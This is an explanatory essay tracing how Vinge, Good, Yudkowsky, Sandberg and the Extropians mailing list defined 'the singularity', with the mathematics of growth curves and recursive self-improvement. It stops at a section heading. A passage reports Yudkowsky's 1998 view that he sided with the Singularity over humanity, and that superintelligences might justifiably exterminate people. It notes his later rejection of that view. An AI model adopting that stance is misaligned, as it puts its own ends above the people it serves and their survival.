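# What "the Singularity" Meant: Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Vinge in the Early Transhumanist Debate

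## Where did the word come from, and what did Vinge mean by it?

The technological singularity, or simply "the singularity", is a hypothetical future turning point after which life would bear little resemblance to anything in human history. People who use the word roughly agree on that much, but they disagree about what the turning point consists of. Some mean the arrival of minds more intelligent than any human, some mean a period of extremely fast progress in technology as a whole, and others mean a date beyond which nobody alive today could predict or even understand events. One of these can happen without another. A civilisation might invent rapidly for centuries without ever producing a mind more intelligent than those it already has, and everyone might fail to foresee even a slow change.

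Much of the argument over the word took place in the late 1990s and early 2000s among transhumanists, people who think that humanity can and should use technology to outgrow its present condition. Their main forum was the Extropians list, the mailing list of the Extropy Institute. The name goes back to *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. More used "extropy" for a measure of intelligence, information, vitality and growth, as a rough opposite of entropy. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, a set of answers for newcomers by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, lists Extropians' typical enthusiasms: space development, life extension, artificial intelligence, drugs to sharpen the mind, and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them). Most members also leaned libertarian.

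This community got the word "singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University. Salon (1999) credited his novella *True Names* (1981) with capturing the essence of life online three years before William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, was a self-taught teenager when he began writing about the singularity, and Vinge's work mattered to him personally. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that Vinge had grown up wanting interstellar empires and had then reasoned his way to a future without them. Yudkowsky held that a good philosophy contradicts the wishes of the person who holds it.

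Anders Sandberg, a Swedish student of computational neuroscience, was more like the community's librarian. He kept the Transhuman Page, a large collection of links and short introductions. On its page about the subject, *The Singularity*, he wrote that there was "no clear definition" and described one of Yudkowsky's essays as "dramatic, original and somewhat irritating".

### The mathematician's singularity and the physicist's

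In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, often because it is undefined there. Templeton, in *We Need a Better Word than "Singularity"*, gives the standard example of 1/x. The function equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is impossible.

Whether a growing quantity reaches infinity in finite time depends on how strongly its growth feeds back on itself. Write x for the quantity, x₀ for its starting value and k for a positive constant. If growth is proportional to the quantity itself (dx/dt = kx), the result is an exponential curve, x₀e^(kt), which becomes enormous but is finite at every date. If growth is proportional to the square of the quantity (dx/dt = kx²), the solution is x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which goes to infinity at t = 1/(kx₀), a finite-time singularity. Between these two cases are equations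 such as dx/dt = kx ln x, where x, if it starts above 1, grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical analysis from the research group Forethought, treats such growth as an important and neglected class.

So the steady doubling of computer power, which people in this debate cited constantly, has no singularity in the mathematician's sense, because no date on an exponential curve is special.

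Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density and stop yielding sensible answers. In *The Singularity*, a short chapter on the metaphor, Brand (1999) quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that at such a point "our ability to predict the future would break down". The centre is surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary from behind which no light escapes, so strictly the horizon blocks an outsider's view, not the singularity. People who applied the image to human history usually wanted it to convey both the failure of theory and the blocked view.

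Vinge eventually explained the analogy in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, his notes for a conference lecture (Vinge, 2005). From mathematics he took the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, and he added that nothing there need become infinite. From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. By this account, his use of the word never required a growth curve with a vertical asymptote.

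### Von Neumann's conversation and Good's explosion

The word has been connected with technological progress since at least 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend. Ulam (1958) recalls one of von Neumann's conversations with friends, about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. This progress, he writes, seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in the form we know.

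That is all Ulam reports, though later writers have based a good deal on it. He describes the topic of a conversation in his own words, so it is not certain which of the two men chose "singularity". "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, and so approaches no limit. Both men knew the term, but Ulam doesn't indicate whether either intended the pun.

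The subject is clearly the pace of technology, not thinking machines, although von Neumann had helped to design some of the first electronic computers. He raised the same concern in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, where he argued that an "accelerating industrial revolution" had run out of room. Since the eighteenth century, technology had always had more territory to spread into, geographically and politically, but by the middle of the twentieth that safety margin had gone.

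Smarter minds enter with I. J. Good, a British statistician. He had the core of the idea by 1959. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research lecture for IBM, argued that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to design a better one, and that "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". His paper of 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and it contains the version that everyone quotes. Good packed the argument into three sentences. Spelled out, it runs like this:

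1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at designing machines than the humans who designed it, and can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine also meets the definition, so it can do the same again.
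5. The repetition produces an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good believed the explosion would follow "unquestionably". Whether repeated redesign would produce one is doubtful, because his definition doesn't specify how much better each machine is than its predecessor, or how long each redesign takes. Princeton's centre for information technology policy, CITP, published an objection on its blog about the size of the gains. If machine design resembles chess, where extra computing power yields smaller and smaller gains, intelligence might improve at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm. After time T it would have grown roughly like T log T, which is barely faster than linear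 growth, so it could improve indefinitely without an explosion.

The length of each redesign cycle matters too. If the first redesign takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, infinitely many redesigns fit into two years. But infinitely many would take forever if each took a year, however large the gains. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues more generally that growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the time per cycle falls rapidly towards zero. An intelligence explosion is therefore a separate claim from a mathematical singularity, and Good claimed only the explosion.

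Good did see that the outcome would be hard to picture. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way". In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he wrote of the machines that ultraintelligent machines will design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But he didn't take the point further, since his subject was how to build the first one.

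### Vinge before 1993

Vinge came to the problem through writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters raise to a human level. The obvious next step was a story about a human whose intelligence is raised further by the same means. The magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, turned that story down, telling Vinge that he could not write it and neither could anyone else. The difficulty is that an author cannot convincingly portray the thoughts of a character far cleverer than himself.

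Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus* that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes the passage under *Singularity*. He argued on the panel that if people ever built an intelligence equal to their own, things would very soon be different, and because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans, the result would be "in some sense unknowable".

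In January 1983, Vinge put this idea into a column of about 900 words for *Omni*, a popular science magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his website, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In its central passage, he predicted that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own. When this happens, he wrote, "human history will have reached a kind of singularity". He compared the change to the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole, which nobody can see into, and expected the world to move far beyond our understanding. He argued that science-fiction writers like himself could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they had to include a nuclear war in between that held back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

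In his central passage in *Omni*, Vinge says that creating greater minds will cause human understanding to fail. He makes no claim there about speed.

The explanation that transhumanists liked to quote comes from Vinge's 1987 story collection, *True Names and Other Dangers*. There he described the singularity as a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must take over. He again tied this to the creation of intelligences greater than our own, but dropped the black hole comparison. Brand quotes almost the same words from Vinge's fiction, in the stories he collected as *Across Realtime*, with the addition that the new models are "beyond our intelligence".

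The association with speed comes from those stories, especially the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Its characters have skipped part of history inside "bobbles", devices that isolate their contents from the passage of time. They emerge to find the Earth empty of people. The records they piece together show that innovations which used to take years were taking months and then days, until the records stop. Nobody in the book witnessed the end, so a reader who knew Vinge only from this novel could easily conclude that the singularity meant accelerating progress with a mysterious outcome. In a 1985 afterword, Vinge predicted that the real event would come within his readers' lifetimes.

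### The 1993 essay

Both sides of the later argument quoted the same conference paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vinge presented it at VISION-21, a symposium held by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute on 30 and 31 March 1993. He opened his abstract with a forecast: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Shortly after that, he added, the human era would end. He knew that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been promising results in thirty years for about thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

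He saw four ways it might happen. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The link between people and computers might become so close that the users could reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve natural human intellect.

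Artificial intelligence is only one item on this list, and Vinge did not think it the easiest. He spent much of the essay on what he called intelligence amplification, or IA, which makes existing human minds more capable. He argued that building on human minds ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Of the IA projects he listed, he thought the use of the internet as a combined human and machine tool was moving fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else.

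His dates rested mainly on hardware. The first three routes all depend on better computers, and computers had improved along what he called an "amazingly steady curve". A comment in a 2013 reprint of Vinge's essay extends the dependence to biology, though indirectly. This reliance on hardware is the weakest part of the case, and Vinge himself supplied much of the evidence against it. At a workshop in August 1992, the company Thinking Machines asked its guests how far computers were from the raw power of a brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of a brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally assumed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Vinge granted that if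 this last group was right, the singularity might never come.

Vinge's argument about speed is separate from the dates. He wrote that progress will be much faster when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that this progress will probably include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time. He supports this with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as much as we differ from the lower animals. Developments that people expected in a million years, if ever, might then arrive within a century.

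The analogy shows that a new kind of problem-solving has sped things up enormously once before. It does not establish that a second jump would be as large, and it leaves out work that thinking cannot speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. Still, Vinge's argument differs from Good's, which depends on a chain of machines, each designing the next. Vinge's first step requires only one mind that thinks better than we do, and he treats the chain as a likely further consequence.

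### Which part of this is the singularity?

The essay contains three separable ideas: greater-than-human intelligence is created, change then follows at runaway speed, and the models people use to understand the world stop working. Vinge believed all three, so he had little reason to distinguish them. Readers have to infer his definition from how he wrote.

Vinge introduces the term when he writes, "I think it's fair to call this event a singularity". He has already used the phrase "this event" twice. The first time, it means the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he would be surprised to see before 2005 or after 2030. The second time, he asks what the consequences of "this event" are and answers that progress will become much more rapid, so the event causes the faster progress. If he kept the same meaning two paragraphs later, "singularity" was his name for the creation of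 greater-than-human intelligence, not for the rapid progress that follows it.

Vinge's meaning is open to some doubt. Just before the sentence that names the Singularity, he describes "this change" as a throwing away of all the previous rules and an exponential runaway, so a reader could fairly take "this event" in the naming sentence to cover the whole upheaval. In the next sentence he describes "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which is the effect on knowledge and looks very much like a definition.

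Vinge quotes Ulam's report of von Neumann's remarks and notes that von Neumann even used the word "singularity". But he thinks von Neumann seems to have had normal progress in mind, not superhuman intellect, whereas "for me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, Vinge continues, we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed, and he declines to call that a singularity. Ulam's sentence describes acceleration and a point past which human life as we know it cannot continue, but it leaves out superhuman intellect as the cause, which Vinge considers essential.

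But a few pages later Vinge uses the same word for something else. He describes a future in which hardware becomes very powerful and then levels off, because nobody can automate the design work needed to improve it further. In that world, he writes, nothing would ever wake up, and there would never be "the intellectual runaway which is ...". Later still, he lists minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves, and calls such things "essential features" of the singularity too.

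The levelled-off future doesn't show whether he meant smarter minds or runaway progress, because it has neither. A world with minds smarter than ours but slow progress would show which he meant, but Vinge never considers one. Because he thought the speed would follow more or less automatically from smarter minds, it made little difference to him which of the two he called the essence, and he may not have noticed that he had called each of them that.

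In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, Vinge described machines smarter than any human and the end of the human era. He said he called this a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". "Completely" was too strong, since he had spent the last section of his 1993 essay guessing at life beyond that point, with minds that communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech and selves that grow or shrink to fit a problem. He was more careful when he described the 1982 panel, saying that the future would be unknowable "in some sense".

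The best reading is that Vinge in 1993 used "the singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and chose the name because human models would fail at that point. He expected the runaway to accompany it so closely that he sometimes spoke as if the runaway were the singularity. In his 2001 *Locus* interview, Vinge said von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing", since Vinge thought the fundamental reason for the singularity was that technology creates something smarter than human. This supports the first reading but doesn't completely rule out the other, because the reason for the singularity could differ from the singularity itself. Vinge had already tried to clarify his meaning on the Extropians list in 1998, but people kept disagreeing about who had read him correctly.

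### The Extropians' own definition

The Extropians' own introductory material gave the word a meaning almost unrelated to Vinge's. Krieger and colleagues begin their answer to "What is the Singularity?" with a feedback loop. A new technology such as agriculture allows a larger population, which has more brains at work, so the next technology arrives sooner. They expect this acceleration to slow down eventually, when technology reaches fundamental limits such as the speed of light. Their singularity is the time in between when progress is fastest, and they call it singular because it happens once in human history.

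Mathematically, this is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve. The standard example is logistic growth, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where r sets the pace and K is the ceiling. Growth is fastest when x reaches half of K. The curve is smooth there, with nothing infinite or undefined, so the definition uses "singular" in the everyday sense of "unique". It also doesn't require a mind smarter than a human, since more people with better tools would be enough. Nor does it imply that anyone's models fail, and someone who knew the curve could in principle work out the date in advance.

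Krieger and colleagues acknowledge in their FAQ that Vinge has "a different definition", which they take from *Marooned in Realtime*. In the novel, humanity speeds up and then vanishes, and they describe the singularity as the horizon past which we can no longer say anything useful about the future. They add that such a horizon should recede as time passes, since it moves along with us. That is a fair point about horizons, but it doesn't apply to Vinge's 1993 essay, where he predicts an event between 2005 and 2030, a range that stays fixed as we approach it. Because they rely on the novel, in which nobody sees what happened, their definition keeps the idea that the future is unknowable but leaves out what causes the singularity.

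Others had already credited Vinge with a singularity defined only by the speed of change. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", printed in *Analog* in 1989, a character says that the singularity "as envisioned by" Vinge will come when technology changes so quickly that trying to keep up overwhelms us. The Extropians' FAQ lists Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction* among ten books that cover the basics of their thought.

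The FAQ also estimates when the singularity will occur, which fits poorly with its definition. It gives about 2035 as the most common guess, a date that Brand also reports as a consensus among enthusiasts. The strongest argument for the timing, according to the FAQ, comes from comparing computers with brains. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing at up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits per second. For the cost of hiring one engineer, an employer in 1998 could buy about 100 personal computers with a combined rate of about 2 × 10¹² bits per second, 50,000 times less than the brain's. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, sixteen doublings close the gap in about 32 years, and the total brainpower available, human plus computer, then starts to jump.

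But a date for the fastest progress in history should depend on when physical limits begin to slow that progress, and the calculation includes no such limits. It estimates when machines will match human brains for the same money, which is much closer to the event Vinge was trying to date.

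## What did Yudkowsky mean by the singularity before 2000?

Yudkowsky took the word from Vinge, along with the belief that minds smarter than ours would bring the singularity about. But in the 1990s he usually said that what made it a singularity was a loop in which intelligence is used to produce more intelligence. He was seventeen when he put his essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the web in November 1996. In the post announcing it to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1996) said the essay would drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human".

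Yudkowsky had already described this idea in a message to the list that the economist Robin Hanson answered a day earlier, on 17 November. Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, quotes him as saying that the essence of the singularity is a loop in which the more intelligent a mind is, the better it is at inventing minds that surpass it. Yudkowsky added that this is why everything goes to infinity.

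### Four years to infinity

The infinity comes from a short calculation. Computers double in speed roughly every two years, a trend loosely called Moore's law. The human engineers who improve them think no faster from one decade to the next. Yudkowsky supposed that artificial intelligences as capable as those engineers take over the job and run on the computers they are improving. Each doubling takes two years of work as the designers experience it, or two "subjective years".

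The first doubling then takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two subjective years in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next one three months, and the total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

After n doublings, the computers are 2ⁿ times faster than at the start, and 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed, which is always less than four. When a doubling finishes t years after the start, the speed is 4/(4 − t) times the starting speed. This is the finite-time singularity of growth proportional to the square of the quantity, with a starting value of 1 and k equal to 1/4. Yudkowsky's argument therefore contained a singularity in the mathematical sense, as he pointed out.

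In this calculation the designers get faster, not smarter. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a 2010 paper also called *The Singularity*, calls Yudkowsky's series a "speed explosion" and traces the argument back to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. He notes that a speed explosion could happen without Good's intelligence explosion, and vice versa. Yudkowsky knew that his calculation didn't need smarter minds. In the message that Hanson quoted, he wrote that "recursive Moore's Law" was enough to outrun any task. The "essence" he named and the calculation he offered for it both describe feedback loops, but only the "essence" depends on intelligence.

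The surviving text of the essay may not be the original. A commenter on *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications*, a page on the forum LessWrong, could not find a version older than one Yudkowsky updated in 2000. But Hanson's reply shows that at least the subjective years and the four-year total date from 1996.

The argument needs every doubling to cost the same two subjective years, however many have gone before. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the extra work would exactly cancel the extra speed. Every doubling would take two calendar years, and the result would be ordinary Moore's law. (Hanson pressed the point that gains get harder when the list debated Vinge in 1998.)

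The argument also requires all the work to happen inside the computers. By the twenty-first doubling, the designers would have about one minute to design, manufacture and install their new hardware. If each generation had to spend just one month in a chip factory, growth would settle down to one doubling a month, which is very fast but only exponential. Chalmers acknowledges that physics rules out a literal infinity, but he thinks the process might still carry speed far beyond the human level before it stopped.

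Hanson made two brief objections at the time. He said that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky hadn't shown that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years. The second objection is more damaging, because Moore's law measures how long a doubling took the entire industry, including its factories, and not how much of that time was spent thinking. Yudkowsky later came to hold much the same view. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from the future would shorten their doubling time from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen.

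Another list member, Leitl (1996), even denied that computer speed was doubling every two years, because memory bandwidth was hardly rising. A slower rate would change the date, but if each doubling took the same amount of subjective work, the series would still add up to twice the length of the first doubling.

Yudkowsky himself did not put much weight on this argument. Ten days after announcing the essay, he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) in a *Fortune* interview. The letter, which he copied to the list as *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, repeats the series with a doubling time of eighteen months, so it reaches infinity after three years. To date the singularity, he compared computers with the brain, much as the Extropians' FAQ did. At his faster rate of doubling, computers would match the brain in about 25 years, and the singularity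 would follow three years later, in about 2025. He then called the arguments "actually totally implausible". He said they were too optimistic, because bacteria in a dish also keep doubling but do not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think.

In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, written two days later, Yudkowsky (1996) outlined how to introduce newcomers to the singularity. He put the subjective-year doublings first because they were the "easiest argument to understand" and would catch attention. The runaway feedback of intelligence amplification came much further down. He considered it an integral part of the singularity, but hard to convey.

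### Horizon and Transcend

By 1998 Yudkowsky had a more careful account. Hanson had invited comments on Vinge's ideas, and in his contribution Yudkowsky gave his plainest definition of these years: "Runaway positive feedback defines the Singularity". He meant this to cover a slow stage and a fast one.

Yudkowsky called the slow stage Horizon. It begins when the first transhuman, a being smarter than humans in general or at least in some speciality, starts to complicate history. Smarter people build better technology for raising intelligence, which produces still smarter people, and the loop repeats. Yudkowsky thought Horizon could last a generation and expected it to be dangerous, with societies breaking down and a threat of nanotechnological war even less sane than nuclear annihilation.

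The fast stage, Transcend, starts once somebody writes a "seed AI". *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document from the end of the decade, describes this as a program that is "initially dumber than human" but can redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to do so again. The loop has only one step because the program improves itself. Yudkowsky wrote in his commentary that the whole process could take a fraction of a second.

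By September 1998, Yudkowsky expected the singularity to come through AI. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, posted to the list on 12 September, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that enhancing human brains by surgery would need years of lead time and would have to begin in infancy. In December 1996, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) had ranked human enhancement first and AI last, because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything as complex as an AI. He still expected the same loop in 1998, but he now thought an AI would start it instead of an enhanced human.

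*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a long follow-up to the commentary, describes how the loop might run or stall. It uses three quantities: the AI's intelligence, the computing power available to it, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence its code gets out of a given amount of power. A more intelligent AI writes more efficient code, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware.

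Whether this continues depends on the size of the return. In a simplified version, each unit of intelligence gained lets the AI gain r more by rewriting itself. If r is 1/2, a first gain of one unit leads to 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, and the AI stalls after gaining two units in all. If r is 1 or more, the gains never shrink. Yudkowsky called the first case a bottleneck, and he called the point where the second case begins the Transcend Point. He placed a Singularity Point further on, where the AI is also clever enough to increase its own computing power, for instance by designing better circuits. In a real system r would vary from one level to another, so an AI might improve quickly for a while and then stop.

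The doubling argument of 1996 assumes a gain from each cycle and calculates how quickly the cycles shorten. *Singularity Analysis* instead examines whether the gains continue, and is vague about timing.

Max More doubted that they would. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and haven't used it to make themselves much smarter. Yudkowsky thought this was the best objection of all, and he strengthened it by observing that nearly all humans operate at about the same level, which might be where any mind hits a bottleneck.

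Yudkowsky answered that humans have never gone through recursive self-improvement, because genes direct the wiring of the brain and the finished brain cannot redesign its own architecture. A seed AI could redesign its own. He guessed that it would stall well below the human level until it understood its architecture, and would then quickly surpass us. He had little evidence beyond EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules but couldn't program new domains for itself. He acknowledged several times that More could be right.

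In the same essay, Yudkowsky considered a case that Vinge never did, in which minds smarter than ours exist but no runaway follows. He thought the reaction might go on forever, reach infinity in finite time, or die out "unimaginably far above human intelligence". If it died out any sooner, he wrote, "it's an Inflexion Point, not a Singularity Point". He also listed bottlenecks among the possible shields from the singularity. In the bottleneck scenario, "Mildly Transhuman" beings, who are enormously fast but basically only as smart as humans, keep living in the same world as everyone else.

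In 1998, then, Yudkowsky required more than greater-than-human intelligence for a singularity. That intelligence also had to drive a feedback loop that raised it much further. His terms are not fully consistent, because he counted Horizon as part of the singularity, and Horizon begins with the first transhuman, before anyone can know whether a runaway will follow. *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) defines the singularity as "simply the creation of greater-than-human intelligence", so a world with transhumans would count even if progress stalled.

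### A real event, with four marks

In September 1998 Hanson was trying to hold the list to Vinge's own concept of the singularity, and Yudkowsky resisted. On 11 September, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that Vinge's paradigm was correct but too abstract for anyone to test, so people needed to argue about a specific model such as a seed AI. Two hours later, Yudkowsky (1998) complained that Hanson treated the singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind, whereas he himself saw it as "a real event that happens to a civilization", which Vinge had noticed rather than invented.

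Yudkowsky nevertheless wanted to show that he and Vinge were talking about the same event. He listed four features of his own version: unknowability, greater-than-human intelligence, changes in the basic rules, and "positive feedback as a fourth principle". Feedback comes last here, whereas in the commentary it defines the singularity. The most likely explanation is that the first three features show what he shared with Vinge and the fourth is his own emphasis, though Vinge had also written of an intellectual runaway.

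Yudkowsky's case for unknowability began with his experience of reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In the December 1996 post, he said that he was still finding things he had missed years after first reading the book, and that he would never match Hofstadter. He reasoned that if one human could be so far beyond another, he had no hope of imagining a transhuman.

Damien Sullivan, another participant, replied that a human with enough paper and time can simulate any computer, and so can in principle understand anything a computer can think. Yudkowsky countered with the example of a process whose output no machine with fewer than 10¹⁸ internal states could produce. A person could work through it step by step, he argued, but a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses could never represent what the whole process was doing. The example shows that following each step is different from understanding,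 but not that the things we would most like to know about the future are of this kind. Yudkowsky partly conceded this, saying he might even bet that the new minds' behaviour towards humans would follow a few simple rules.

When Yudkowsky wrote of changes in the basic rules, he meant the loss of three foundations that he thought human life rests on: evolution, large-scale physics and game theory. Designers with superintelligence would have no use for evolution's products. They would also find ordinary matter wasteful, since a basketball in flight uses septillions of particles to trace a simple curve when each particle could be computing. And minds that didn't compete, or competed in ways unlike ours, would not need the social emotions.

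The remaining mark, greater intelligence, was harder to define. Hal Finney, a regular on the list, asked what each machine was supposed to be better at. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that a superintelligence "is defined by its capability to remake the world". In the early steps, he said, a seed AI would improve itself one module at a time, and each module would have an obvious test, such as its speed or whether a new chess module could beat the chess computer Deep Blue. These tests apply only to modules and leave open whether a long series of such improvements adds up to general intelligence, which was Finney's worry.

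Yudkowsky called his own view the Strong Singularity, as opposed to the Soft. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, stated it as the hypothesis that transhuman intelligence would pass very quickly from around five times the human level to nanotechnology and billions of times the human level. He didn't define the Soft version, but he clearly rejected a slow, humanly understandable future of material plenty, which he called "UnSingular". When Hanson asked him about explosive growth in the world economy, he replied that he neither knew nor cared.

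His argument in that post depends on some, but not all, of eight listed assumptions. Several are about what technology can do, such as computers matching the brain's processing power and nanotechnology producing more computers quickly. But another is that intelligence above a certain level "can rapidly improve itself or design a successor", which is most of what Hanson was asking him to prove. He also set aside five possibilities he had no argument against, including that humanity destroys itself first and that every superintelligence commits suicide or leaves the universe. He concluded that a Strong Singularity was the most likely result if none of the five was true, but he did not estimate how likely they were.

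In the same post, Yudkowsky also rejected the reasoning behind the doubling series. He now called the argument from Moore's law "specious" unless it came from a researcher who could say exactly how to build the faster machines, and he dismissed historical analogies on both sides.

### Allegiance to the singularity

For Yudkowsky, the singularity was also a goal. "Staring into the Singularity" offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. When other Extropians complained of singularity-worship and warned that it bred passivity, he protested that they had it backwards, and that people should build transhumans quickly and let them handle everything else. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", a date he described in the 1998 commentary as a target, not a prediction.

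Yudkowsky opens that commentary by warning readers that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He said he didn't know whether singularities upgrade the species that produce them or take those species apart for spare atoms. If he had to choose between humanity and the Singularity, he said, he would side with the Singularity.

He argued for this on the grounds that, although he could not work out what is ultimately good, minds far more intelligent than his would be better at working it out, more likely to be influenced by the answer, and better equipped to act on it. Creating such minds would therefore serve the good, whatever it turned out to be. He thought they would also see any sound objection that a human could raise. If they exterminated us, they would do so for reasons that we would accept if we were intelligent enough to understand them.

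The weak step is the claim that the answer would influence them. Even if there are moral truths, a mind might know all of them and not care. Yudkowsky argued in *Singularity Analysis* that a mind that keeps rewriting itself will tend to lose arbitrary goals, because nothing supports them, and to keep those that reason supports. He gave an 85% chance that the rational goals are certain to win beyond some level of intelligence. This still assumes that reason supports some goals over others, whatever a mind already wants. In the commentary he admitted that morality might instead be arbitrary and a product of evolution, in which case he "could be suicidally wrong".

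The same reasoning led him to call it a hideously bad idea to give an AI a goal such as serving humans, since the AI might reinterpret both "serve" and "humans". He thought that what a superintelligence did with us would depend on whether it needed our atoms, whether it valued us, and whether it would upgrade us by force. If it needed the atoms and didn't value us, we would die. He said he hadn't the vaguest idea how any of this would turn out, but he still recommended hurrying.

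He did not hold this position for long. In the 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky recalled that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but no longer assumed that such ethics would look like kindness to us. He later wrote on his personal website that he considered everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes the essays in which he defined the singularity by feedback and those in which he narrowed his definition.

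## What did Sandberg mean by the singularity?

Over several years, Sandberg classified the meanings other people gave the term, said which one he preferred, and complained about the mood in which the mailing list discussed them. Unlike Yudkowsky, he never campaigned for one definition. None of his definitions requires anyone to build a superintelligent machine.

### Three varieties

The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who had published a book on the singularity called *The Spike* in 1997, reported Sandberg's list of varieties the following year. He did so in his contribution to the discussion of Vinge's ideas that Hanson had organised. The list has three items:

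- In the Transcension, people become more than human. They augment themselves, or upload their minds into computers, and change into "something completely different and unknowable".
- The Inflexion Point is the definition from the Extropians' FAQ, the moment of fastest progress on an S-shaped curve.
- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which we can't predict or understand much of what happens, because it has become too weird.

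These descriptions are mostly in Broderick's words. Broderick, not Sandberg, compared the Transcension to the Parousia, the Second Coming of Christ. He quoted Sandberg directly only where Sandberg was criticising the idea.

The three varieties concern different things: what people turn into, how a growth curve bends, and what anyone alive today can know. A Wall does not require any change in human nature. Somebody in 1700 could not have foreseen the economy of 1998, although the people running it had much the same brains as their ancestors. The Transcension does bring a Wall with it, since its outcome is unknowable by definition. Broderick noticed that the two look alike and put it down to our ignorance. (Vinge replied that the Wall was part of what he had wanted the word to convey.)

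The list doesn't include greater-than-human intelligence as a separate variety. The Transcension comes closest, because people who become more than human presumably also become smarter. But it describes a change in humans, so if somebody built a superintelligent AI and humans stayed as they were, that would be a singularity for Vinge but not a Transcension.

Sandberg called the Transcension "the most dangerous of the three versions". He thought it stops people thinking, because they can end a discussion by saying that we cannot predict anything about the world after the singularity, just as believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God. He also thought it encourages fatalism, because people come to see the Transcension as Destiny, all-powerful and inevitable, and feel helpless.

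Neither reason shows that the Transcension won't happen. If the world after it were unknowable, people would be right to stop speculating about it. Sandberg's objection works only if we can know something about that world or at least influence how we get there. He argued on the list that we can influence how we get there.

### "Destiny itself"

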